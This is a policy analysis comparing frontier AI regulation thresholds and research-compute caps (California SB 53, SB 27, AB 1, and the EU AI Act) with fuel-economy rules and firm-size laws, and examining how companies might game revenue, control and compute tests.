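A company could divide its research spending among several subsidiaries so that none of them reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can look past the legal separation between companies, labour law can treat businesses that operate as one as a single employer, and banking law has tests for whether one company controls another. With so few companies at the frontier, a sham subsidiary would also be easy to notice. This is persuasive where a parent controls its subsidiaries, but many AI companies depend on each other without one controlling the other.

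**Spin-offs and investors.** The state laws count the revenue of companies under common control, but none of them defines control. American banking law presumes control when an investor holds 25% of a class of voting shares, and investors in banks often stop at 24.9%. A technology company might spin off its laboratory, keep 40% of the shares and remain its main supplier of chips. Whether the parent's revenue still counts would depend on how a regulator or court interprets "control".

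Two companies with revenues of $300 million each could set up a joint venture to run a laboratory that sells nothing. If neither owner controls it, the laboratory has no affiliates and falls in the lower tier. New York and Illinois define "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, which might let a regulator treat the owners as one developer with $600 million in revenue. SB 53 does not include that definition.

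If a large company buys a small, well-funded laboratory, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer because it now has a rich affiliate. If the company buys only the model, the laboratory stays small, and the buyer has not trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes companies that only use, license or host other developers' models from the two types of developer that New York covers.

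Technology companies have already made deals that stop short of a full purchase. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. No AI safety law gave Microsoft a reason to do this. Britain's competition regulator decided that it could review the deal as a merger, so a law can apply to a deal because of what it achieves rather than its legal form. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, but only from large frontier developers.

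Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. The three business groups asked California to make clear that the original developer is not responsible for versions that unaffiliated parties have substantially changed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, contained such a rule. It did not treat the original developer as the frontier developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and it covered the person who modified the model only if they met the definition of a frontier developer themselves.

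The text Illinois enacted has neither sentence, so it is unclear how far the original developer's duties extend. Including them would have given developers more certainty. But because small modifications rarely use 10^26 operations, it might also have left no one with duties for the modified version. It would be more practical to require the original developer to assess, before release, how easily others could remove a model's safeguards, because it can test this but can't monitor every copy.

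### Ferrari's independence from Fiat

Vehicle rules also include tests of company size. Under CAFE, a company that makes fewer than 10,000 passenger cars a year worldwide can apply for an easier standard. Before their repeal, the EPA's greenhouse gas rules offered similar relief to companies that sold fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year in the United States. EPA's *Determinations of Light-Duty Vehicle Alternative Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2020) explains that these companies often make only a few high-performance models, so they have little room to offset one vehicle's emissions with another's.

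Ferrari was small enough to qualify on its own, but it belonged to Fiat, which also controlled Chrysler. The EPA normally combined the sales of related companies, but it made an exception for those that could show they were "operationally independent". It accepted Ferrari's claim from model year 2012. Ferrari urged California to adopt the same exception.

The EPA's criteria included separate research and production facilities, no engines or platforms from related companies, and limited overlap between boards of directors. Ferrari had a reasonable claim to independence, since it designed and built its own cars. But the criteria tested whether the two companies operated separately, not whether the group could afford to comply. So Fiat could own most of Ferrari and receive most of its profits while Ferrari kept the benefits of being small.

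Another federal rule treated the same relationship differently. NHTSA had excused Ferrari, as a small manufacturer, from filing quarterly reports on possible safety defects. According to Gardner Business Media's *Ferrari Fined in U.S. for Not Filing Safety Reports*, that exemption ended in 2011 when Fiat began selling the Fiat 500 in the United States. Ferrari did not file the reports for three years and was fined $3.5 million.

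Ferrari separated from Fiat Chrysler between October 2015 and January 2016. NHTSA's *Exemptions From Average Fuel Economy Standards; Passenger Automobile Average Fuel Economy Standards* (2024) gave it easier CAFE standards for model years 2016 to 2018 and 2020. Ferrari shipped 10,131 cars in 2019, just over the 10,000-car limit, which probably explains why that year was left out. It has exceeded the limit every year since 2021, so it did not stay small to keep the exemption. At the former penalty rate, missing the standard by 20 mpg would have cost $3,400 per car, a small amount for cars that sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

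Exempting small carmakers also has little effect on fuel use. NHTSA estimated that the easier standards it had proposed for Ferrari and six other companies would increase fuel use by about 40 million gallons over the vehicles' lifetimes, or 0.0019% of national consumption. Fuel use depends on how many cars a company sells, so a small carmaker can do only limited harm. But a small AI developer could cause great harm with one dangerous model, however little the developer earns.

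The state AI laws are stricter than the EPA was because they count a controlling parent's revenue even if the laboratory operates independently. They are weaker when a laboratory depends on a company that does not control it. A legislature could adapt the EPA's criteria for independence to identify such dependence, and add a backer's revenue to the laboratory's if the backer supplied money, chips or engineers on terms it did not offer other customers.

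### French companies with 49 employees

France offers clearer evidence that companies respond to a legal test of their size. Many labour laws there have applied only to companies with at least 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to follow special procedures for large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports that in 2000 France had about 400 manufacturing companies with 49 employees and fewer than half as many with 50.

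The economists used the shape of this drop to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, a company's productivity determines how many people it employs, but some companies that would otherwise grow past 50 employees stop at 49. The best fit to the data implied that the rules cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fully adjust, and 1.3% if they could.

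The pile-up of companies at 49 employees is directly visible in the data, but the estimated losses depend on the model, which is why the two estimates differ. The pile-up is also weaker in payroll records than in tax data, so some companies may have falsely reported fewer staff instead of gaming the threshold by staying small.

AI developers have less reason to stay just below a revenue threshold. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, the heavier duties above it cost $5 million a year, and a company keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The company would gain by turning away customers only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million. If its revenue triples every year, it would pass through that range in about a week, and turning customers away would also alarm its investors.

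Moving revenue or ownership to another company could cost much less than giving up sales. French courts can treat legally separate companies as one employer for some purposes, which limits the benefit of splitting a business. In the American AI laws, a clear definition of corporate control would probably prevent more avoidance than lowering the revenue threshold from $500 million back to $100 million.

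## Would limits on a developer's total computing repeat the problems of fleet averaging?

Limits on a developer's total computing would repeat some of the problems of fleet averaging. If a law caps the share of computing that a developer may spend on research, the developer can do more research whenever it uses more computing to serve customers, much as selling electric cars lets automakers sell less efficient petrol ones. A cap on the amount of research computing avoids this, but developers could still relabel research as something else or move it to another company. Both kinds of cap also have a problem that fuel economy rules never had, because a safe model does not make up for the harm a dangerous one causes in the way that an efficient car makes up for the extra fuel an inefficient one burns.

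### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, as California's new legislative session opened. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Legislators can still amend or reject any part of it. They begin substantive work on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

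The bill aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power developers devote to this work and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

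Developers would publish monthly reports, for independent evaluators to verify, showing how they divide their computing between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The emergency services office could also require them to devote a minimum share of computing to risk mitigation. Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance, in addition to the proportional ones.

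Accounts of the bill differ on when a cap would apply. The first Focal News article describes a cap that would apply without any triggering condition. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) instead says the office could impose a cap after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal adds that the office would first have to review less burdensome options. Under this second version, the office might never impose a cap, whereas one written into the law would bind from the start.

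Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. Data Governance Signal calls the covered companies "large frontier developers", the term SB 53 uses for companies that pass both its compute and revenue thresholds. If SB 27 keeps that definition, whether its cap on total computing covers a company will still depend on the size of a single training run. A company that trained every model with less than 10^26 operations would be exempt no matter how much research it did, unless the companion bill AB 1 lowers the compute threshold.

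### Logging and classifying every job

A share cap requires someone to account for everything a company's chips do. Larsen and Dean published a four-step method for this three weeks before Becker introduced the bill.

First, the company logs every job and the hours its AI chips spent on it. For a research job, the company records the person responsible, the code and the data, with links to any other jobs that the job started. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text later feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

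Second, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It sorts the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, using both AI classifiers and human reviewers, and estimates how much computing sat idle. Larsen and Dean give an example of the result:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
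| Idle chips, including spares and new machines | 7% |
| Research and development with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |

Third, the company publishes these figures, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classified as not advancing capabilities. Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

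Larsen and Dean suggest a sample of about 30 projects, chosen in proportion to their computing. If the company had misclassified 10% of the computing in that category, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project. If it had misclassified 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report and about 91% over four reports. The sample helps only if the auditor can recognise a misclassified project from its description.

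They say this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to defeat it. They worry most about research run on computing outside the company's own count and capabilities work that the company classifies as something else. Both can happen without explicit deception, as staff adapt their work to the measure. Executives might also lie, or employees might hide work from them.

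Larsen and Dean estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure. Only a working audit could confirm this design estimate, and how much the error matters depends on the cap. Suppose a law capped capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing. If the error were 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If the error were 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%.

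They also want penalties for misreporting. A company could first publish the figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move them to its financial disclosures or to reports under a stricter law. They expect legal liability to prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure the figures were true.

### Customer growth under a share cap

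Suppose a developer uses 30 units of computing for research and 70 to serve customers, and the law caps research at 30% of the total. If s is the cap, as a fraction, and c is the computing that goes to everything else, then:

permitted research = c × s ÷ (1 − s)

With 70 units for customers, the developer may use 70 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 30 units for research. If customer use grows to 120 units, it may use about 51 for research. The developer can therefore increase its research computing by 71% without exceeding the unchanged cap.

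| Rule | Research permitted with 70 units for customers | Research permitted with 120 units for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share cap of 30% | 30 | 51 |
| Share cap of 15% | 12 | 21 |
| Absolute cap of 30 units | 30 | 30 |

Electric vehicles had a similar effect under fleet averaging, but they could only return the fleet's petrol use to its original level unless the rules counted an electric car more than once. Under a share cap, customer growth can push research well above its original level. In this respect, the cap is more like CAFE's lack of a limit on sales, because twice as many vehicles with the same average fuel economy can burn twice as much fuel.

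AI companies want more customers anyway, so most of this growth would not be gaming. A developer could offer its service below cost to gain research capacity, but in the example it would have to supply 50 extra units to customers for 21 extra units of research. That would rarely be worthwhile unless the customers covered most of the cost. If a law counted idle chips in the total, a company could raise its research allowance more cheaply by buying machines and leaving them off. Larsen and Dean list idle computing separately, so a legislature could easily leave it out.

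Even without gaming, growth can undo the effect of a strict cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, research and the customer use that feeds into it take up 66% of computing. For a company with 100 units of computing, a 15% cap would cut these uses from 66 units to 15. If total computing then tripled every year, they could return to 66 units in about 16 months while staying under the cap.

A share cap also allows the most research to the company with the most customers. Under a 30% cap, a developer that uses 120 units of computing for customers may use 51 for research, while a rival that uses 20 for customers may use fewer than 9. A laboratory with no customers could comply only by devoting 70% of its active computing to safety work. Under SB 53's revenue test, such a laboratory would probably be exempt and could use all its computing for research.

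Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, supports other provisions of SB 27 but worries about fractional caps. That worry is well grounded in the arithmetic.

An absolute cap avoids the problem because the cap stays the same when a developer gains customers. But better methods let a developer achieve more with the same 30 units, so the cap would become less strict over time, as fixed training thresholds do. Regulators would also have to decide where to set it. A single cap for every company would ignore differences in size, while one based on past use would reward the companies that had done the most research and encourage others to do more before the baseline date.

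Quarterly adjustment could make a cap on research's share of computing work almost like an absolute cap. To hold research at 30 units while customer use grew from 70 to 120, the emergency services office would have to lower the cap from 30% to 20%. If that growth took a year, research could rise by only about 14% between reviews. But the office would have to act every quarter, and it might fall behind if each cut required new findings and another review of alternatives.

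Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a rival bill that would temporarily stop all development of self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as part of a package with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The pause is in effect an absolute cap of zero, so customer growth could not loosen it. The state would still have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, and companies would have more to gain from a favourable decision.

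### Research, safety work or customer service?

Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. Research and development counts unless it has minimal effect on capabilities. They admit they cannot draw a crisp line, but think the exact definition matters little as long as the work outside the cap cannot do much to advance capabilities.

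A designer can make a crossover qualify as a light truck by adding features such as ground clearance. An AI company would instead have to show what a piece of work is likely to achieve. It could not do so by adding a feature, but an auditor would find the claim much harder to check than a car's ground clearance.

Many computing jobs serve more than one purpose. A test of how well a model can hack helps its developer judge the danger and shows engineers which skills to improve. A method for seeing how a model reaches its answers may expose deception and reveal why training went wrong. Engineers may use the same internal coding assistant for a safety project and for work on the next model.

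Computing used to serve customers can also produce training material, because a company can train on its conversations with them. Larsen and Dean therefore treat customer use that feeds into training as a separate part of the total, which stops a company from generating training data and counting it as customer service. Their method is weaker where a company has promised not to keep a customer's data, because an auditor then has no transcript to read. A regulator could not simply ban these promises, since they protect customers' privacy.

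SB 27 could make relabelling more valuable by combining a cap on research with a minimum for risk mitigation. Suppose the cap is 30% of computing and the minimum is 10%. A company that uses 34% of its computing for capabilities research, 6% for safety and 60% for customers breaks both rules. If it reclassifies four percentage points of research as safety work, it meets both without changing what its chips do. Chrysler gained twice in the same way when the PT Cruiser counted as a light truck, because the PT Cruiser raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's trucks and was left out of the average for its cars.

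Technical monitoring can help with part of this. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) examine whether cloud companies could detect developers that split or disguise large training jobs to avoid regulation. They compare the practice to splitting a bank transaction to stay below a reporting limit. Cloud companies already record which hardware a customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, which can help distinguish training from running models for users or from work unrelated to AI.

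The records are much less useful for separating safety research from capabilities research. Both can involve training the same model on the same chips, but they differ in what the researchers hope to learn. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the code, the data and someone who understands the project, which is why Larsen and Dean rely on detailed logs and sampled projects. These needs also make independent evaluation expensive, and Becker has said that the cost under SB 27 is still undetermined.

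### Pooling and splitting

If two companies could pool their computing under a share cap, as Fiat Chrysler and Tesla pooled their cars in Europe, one could count the other's customer computing to justify more research. Suppose the developer with 30 units of research and 70 of customer use pools with a company that uses 100 units for customers and none for research. Under a 30% cap, the developer could then use about 73 units for research without either company adding any computing for customers.

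Nothing in the public descriptions of SB 27 suggests that it would let separate companies pool their computing totals, but a merger or a rule that counted affiliates' computing together could have the same effect. A share cap therefore needs a strict test for when companies may combine their totals. An absolute cap creates the opposite incentive, because a company with a cap of 30 units gains nothing from a partner's customers but could gain another 30 units by splitting in two. That kind of cap needs a strict test for when companies must combine their totals.

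A company could also pay a partner the rules don't cover to do research on the partner's own machines. Ford moved the Crown Victoria out of its domestic fleet by buying foreign parts, and a developer could likewise move research out of its total by buying the results. Larsen and Dean would have each company state explicitly that it is not using outside computing this way, so that it could be held liable if the statement were false.

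Seferis and Fist think that regulators could detect work spread across several cloud companies. They assume that fewer than ten providers can handle frontier training, that each knows its customers, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that took three years or more would be out of date. The assumption about shared reporting is the weakest, because such reporting exists only in part and would need agreement between countries. Developers such as Google also own data centres, so no independent provider would keep records of the work done there.

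### Why danger does not average out

Pooling did less harm in the car industry because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever car emits it. Fuel economy rules are meant to reduce total fuel use, and the fleet average is a reasonable guide to that total. An efficient car can offset an inefficient one because both burn fuel and a buyer usually drives one instead of the other. A safe AI model does not offset a dangerous one, because someone can still steal or misuse the dangerous model.

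Suppose a developer has n models and each has its own independent chance, p, of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If one of a developer's ten models has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other nine have none, the average chance per model is 0.5%, but the overall chance of a catastrophe is 5%. Adding 90 harmless models lowers the average to 0.05% and leaves the overall chance at 5%. A rule that judged the developer on its average would reward it for training more harmless models, even though they made no one safer.

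Vehicle safety rules reflect this difference. NHTSA lets an automaker average fuel economy across its fleet but applies crash standards to each vehicle, so an automaker cannot offset one car with faulty airbags by selling nine with good ones. Rules that test individual AI models are more like the crash standards than like CAFE.

A share cap does not literally average danger, but it also does not show whether danger is concentrated in one model. A developer capped at 30% could use its whole allowance on 30 small experiments or on one very capable model, and its monthly report would show 30% either way. Some models can reduce the danger from others, for example by checking requests for misuse. How much they reduce it depends on how well they work, but a minimum share for risk mitigation would measure only how much computing they use.

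Supporters of SB 27 can reply that the cap is meant to control the pace of development, and that SB 53 would still regulate individual models. Becker argues that a "race dynamic" pushes companies to move faster than their safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who backs the bill, says companies neglect basic safety practices because they are unwilling to fall behind. A limit on all the leading companies would ease that pressure, since each would know its main rivals had to slow down too.

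This is a good reason to regulate total computing. A company's research as a whole affects how quickly its next models arrive, so total computing is a better unit for regulating pace than any single training run. The argument supports an absolute limit more strongly than a cap on share, because developers under a share cap could continue the race by competing for customers. SB 27's waiting period before a developer uses a new model internally avoids both weaknesses because it applies to each model and customer growth cannot shorten it. However, the state would have to define when an updated model counts as new.

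Some critics call such bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they claim to restrain. Mowshowitz replies that SB 27 would restrict only the frontier companies, putting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is persuasive for the bill as a whole, since smaller rivals would have no cap. Among the covered companies, however, a share cap would still favour those with the most customers.

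Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but would not have done so a year earlier for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz changed position out of urgency, and now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That may justify accepting an imperfect rule, but it also makes the choice of cap more important. A share cap that customer growth loosens within months would provide little of the delay supporters want.

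## Who moves the line when it is in the wrong place?

Either a legislature or an agency has to move a legal line, and the history of CAFE suggests that neither will reliably do it. The American standard for cars stayed at 27.5 mpg for about two decades, and for six of those years Congress stopped NHTSA from proposing a change. AI laws give different bodies the job of revising compute thresholds, but so far none has moved one. By December 2026, California legislators had a bill before them that would cut the state's threshold to a tenth of its present level.

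### Two decades at 27.5 mpg

The 1975 law let NHTSA amend the car standard, but either house of Congress could block a figure above 27.5 mpg or below 26.0. NHTSA first used this power after petrol prices fell in the mid-1980s, buyers returned to larger cars, and General Motors and Ford asked for relief. It lowered the standard to 26.0 mpg for model years 1986 to 1988, the lowest figure it could choose without going to Congress. It restored 27.5 mpg for 1990, and the standard stayed there through 2010.

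Attempts to raise fuel economy standards in the 1990s failed. In 1990 a Senate bill to raise each automaker's average by about 40% fell three votes short of ending a filibuster. In 1994 NHTSA began work on higher standards for light trucks, which it could set without a check from Congress. Congress responded by barring the Department of Transportation from spending money to prepare or propose any change to CAFE standards, and renewed the ban every year through fiscal year 2001. The light truck standard stayed at 20.7 mpg for model years 1996 to 2004.

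The ban explains only part of the freeze in the car standard. Soon after the ban ended, NHTSA raised the truck standard to 22.2 mpg for model year 2007, but it left the car standard alone until Congress rewrote the law in 2007. Cheap petrol had also removed much of the public pressure for change. Engines kept improving, but automakers used most of the improvement to make cars heavier and more powerful.

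### How an easy class gains defenders

Suppose a tighter truck standard would cost automakers $500 per truck, in a market of 16 million vehicles a year. The industry's annual cost would be about $1.4 billion if trucks were 17% of sales, as in 1980, and $3.8 billion if they were 48%, as in 2004. Automakers therefore have more reason to defend the easier class as more vehicles move into it. If the tighter standard also saved 200 million drivers a total of $3.8 billion, each would gain about $19, which is too little to make most people contact a senator.

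Companies also build factories around a profitable class, so workers, dealers and local politicians come to depend on it. In March 2002, during debate on an energy bill that never became law, the Senate voted 56 to 44 to hold pickups at 20.7 mpg. Pickup owners were a large constituency by then, and Detroit's automakers and their main union both opposed sharp increases in the standard.

But a strict line can also gain defenders. Chrysler had spent heavily to reach 27.5 mpg, and it opposed lowering the standard in the 1980s because its rivals would avoid a cost it had already paid. An AI company that already publishes safety reports has a similar reason to want its competitors covered.

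A threshold of 10^26 operations benefits any developer whose best models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Investors and customers who build products on those models could help the developers defend the threshold, much as assembly plants in swing states help carmakers defend loopholes. Business groups also value having the same definition in California, New York and Illinois. If California changes its number, the three states will no longer share a definition unless the other two legislatures follow.

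### Who can change the number?

The European Commission has the most direct power to move the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technology makes this necessary. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

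The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the number. The threshold was still 10^25 in August 2026, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. The Commission can also give a developer relief without changing the threshold, because the developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This makes a badly placed threshold easier to tolerate, which may be one reason the number has lasted.

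SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology a weaker role. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It can recommend a higher or lower threshold, but only a new statute can make the change.

The California Legislature's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required the Government Operations Agency to reset the compute threshold by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. If the agency missed the first deadline, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until it acted.

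| Law | Who changes the number | How often | Can it move both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | When necessary, with no schedule | Yes |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Advice every year | Yes, by a new statute |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Every year from 2027 | On paper; in practice mostly upwards |

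Under SB 1047, the agency could raise the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect because the bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing also cost more than $100 million. The agency could not change that figure, which rose with inflation. At roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, so cutting the threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more models. If computing prices halved, a model would have needed at least 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, even if the agency had set a lower threshold.

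Requiring an agency to act every year is still better than letting it choose when to act, because the agency then has to defend the number in public. But NHTSA was also required to set truck standards, and Congress overrode that requirement with a single clause in a spending bill. An agency can also loosen a rule, as NHTSA did for General Motors and Ford.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

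The dispute of 2026 began with a policy paper, the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. It proposed that federal safety duties apply to developers that both train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, although the framework does not clearly give the agency the power to change them.

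Anthropic bases the figure on its understanding of how much compute it takes to train potentially dangerous models, and expects that amount may fall. The strongest argument for the lower threshold is that most of Anthropic's own 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would miss systems that Anthropic itself regards as needing safeguards.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. David Sacks replied the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's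 ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks's best argument is about fixed costs, and EconoTimes reports that Sacks returned to it on 30 November. Suppose that compliance costs any developer $2 million a year. That is 3.3% of a start-up's $60 million research budget, but only 0.03% of a larger company's $6 billion research budget. The start-up could easily afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $10 million.

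This would be a serious objection to a law with only a compute threshold. It is much weaker against Anthropic's framework, which would exempt the start-up until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion on research. If the draft bill keeps that test, as the spokesperson's statement implies, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese business journalist's analysis, names only five companies that now meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That list is probably too short, since Amazon and Alibaba also train large models and spend heavily on AI. 陈 nonetheless shares part of Sacks's concern, arguing that established companies can adapt most cheaply while later entrants face high costs to enter.

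Both sides have something to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-ups that avoid regulation are worth more to their investors. He also doubts the need for new rules of this kind. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, and *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". So raising the line to 10^27 might not be enough to win his support.

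Anthropic would gain if its competitors had to pay for work it already does, much as Chrysler would have in the 1980s. But because of the size test, the lower line would mainly burden Anthropic's largest rivals, which can afford the work, and it would also cover more of Anthropic's own models. The choice of 10^25 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic wants to keep small companies out.

Other parts of the draft serve the company's interests more plainly. A lower threshold does little good if the duties above it are weak, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed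 a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That could recreate the conditions that froze the car standard. Federal law bars states from setting their own fuel economy standards, so when Congress refused to change the federal standard, no state could adopt a different one. After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company's June framework had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal system.

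Congress has not settled on a compute threshold. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act uses 10^26, as the three states do, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed to Congress again at the end of November, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company.

### California's turn towards 10^25

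On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations for stronger state rules. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists baseline state standards for all AI companies, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap self-improving AI. It contains no new compute threshold. If the standards covered every AI company, a threshold would matter only for duties added on top of them.

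The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the threshold, prepared the report with advice from four outside experts. The state has a stake partly because its agencies would gain considerable power. Newsom also had a political reason to look tougher than Washington, and he used the announcement to attack President Trump's record on AI. But he leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any bill that follows.

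Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. It would lower the compute threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 to 10^25. It would also replace the $500 million revenue threshold with a spending test, so that the strongest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

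These two changes would close most of the gap left by SB 53's tests. The well-funded laboratory with little revenue and the efficient developer that stays below 10^26 operations would both count as large frontier developers, while the law would still not cover the retailer with its own small model.

Developers' duties would also grow. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state would assign evaluators inside the large developers. Bauer-Kahan argues that the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them. A lower threshold supports mandatory reporting, which is of little use if the models most likely to cause an incident fall below the line.

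Sacks's objection has more force against AB 1 than against Anthropic's framework, because some of AB 1's duties apply to every frontier developer. A start-up that spends $60 million a year on research and trains one model using 2 × 10^25 operations would avoid the embedded evaluators but not the lower tier of duties. Legislators could keep compliance costs low for that tier, for example by providing a short standard form for the risk assessment.

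AB 1 has the same sponsors as SB 27, the bill to cap research computing. Mowshowitz reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed AB 1 and that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, which improves its chances. The employees' support does not commit the companies, but it is notable because the bill would burden them. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill and expects legislators to fix its technical problems.

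### How many models does each line cover?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only a few of them had passed 10^26, starting with xAI's Grok 3 that February. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 90% ranges for model counts at the end of 2028.

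| Threshold | June 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 models | About 54 to 86 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | A few | About 30 | 45 to 148 |

The figure for 10^25 at the end of 2026 is an interpolation that assumes steady percentage growth from 33 models to each end of the 2028 range. The forecasts for 10^26 may be too high, because forecasters made them when they expected training runs to keep growing quickly, before Anthropic disclosed how many of its recent models had stayed at or below that level.

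The number of developers matters more than the number of models, because developers bear the cost. The 12 developers in Epoch AI's count averaged nearly three models each. At that ratio, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about 37 to 111 developers by the end of 2028. The true figure is probably lower, since the same companies keep releasing new models. The counts are also cumulative, so a developer that trained one large model in 2025 stays in them even if no one uses that model anymore.

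A size test reduces these numbers. Anthropic's conditions would cover perhaps five or ten of the 12 developers. AB 1 has a lower spending threshold, so its upper tier would cover more of them, and its lower tier would cover all 12.

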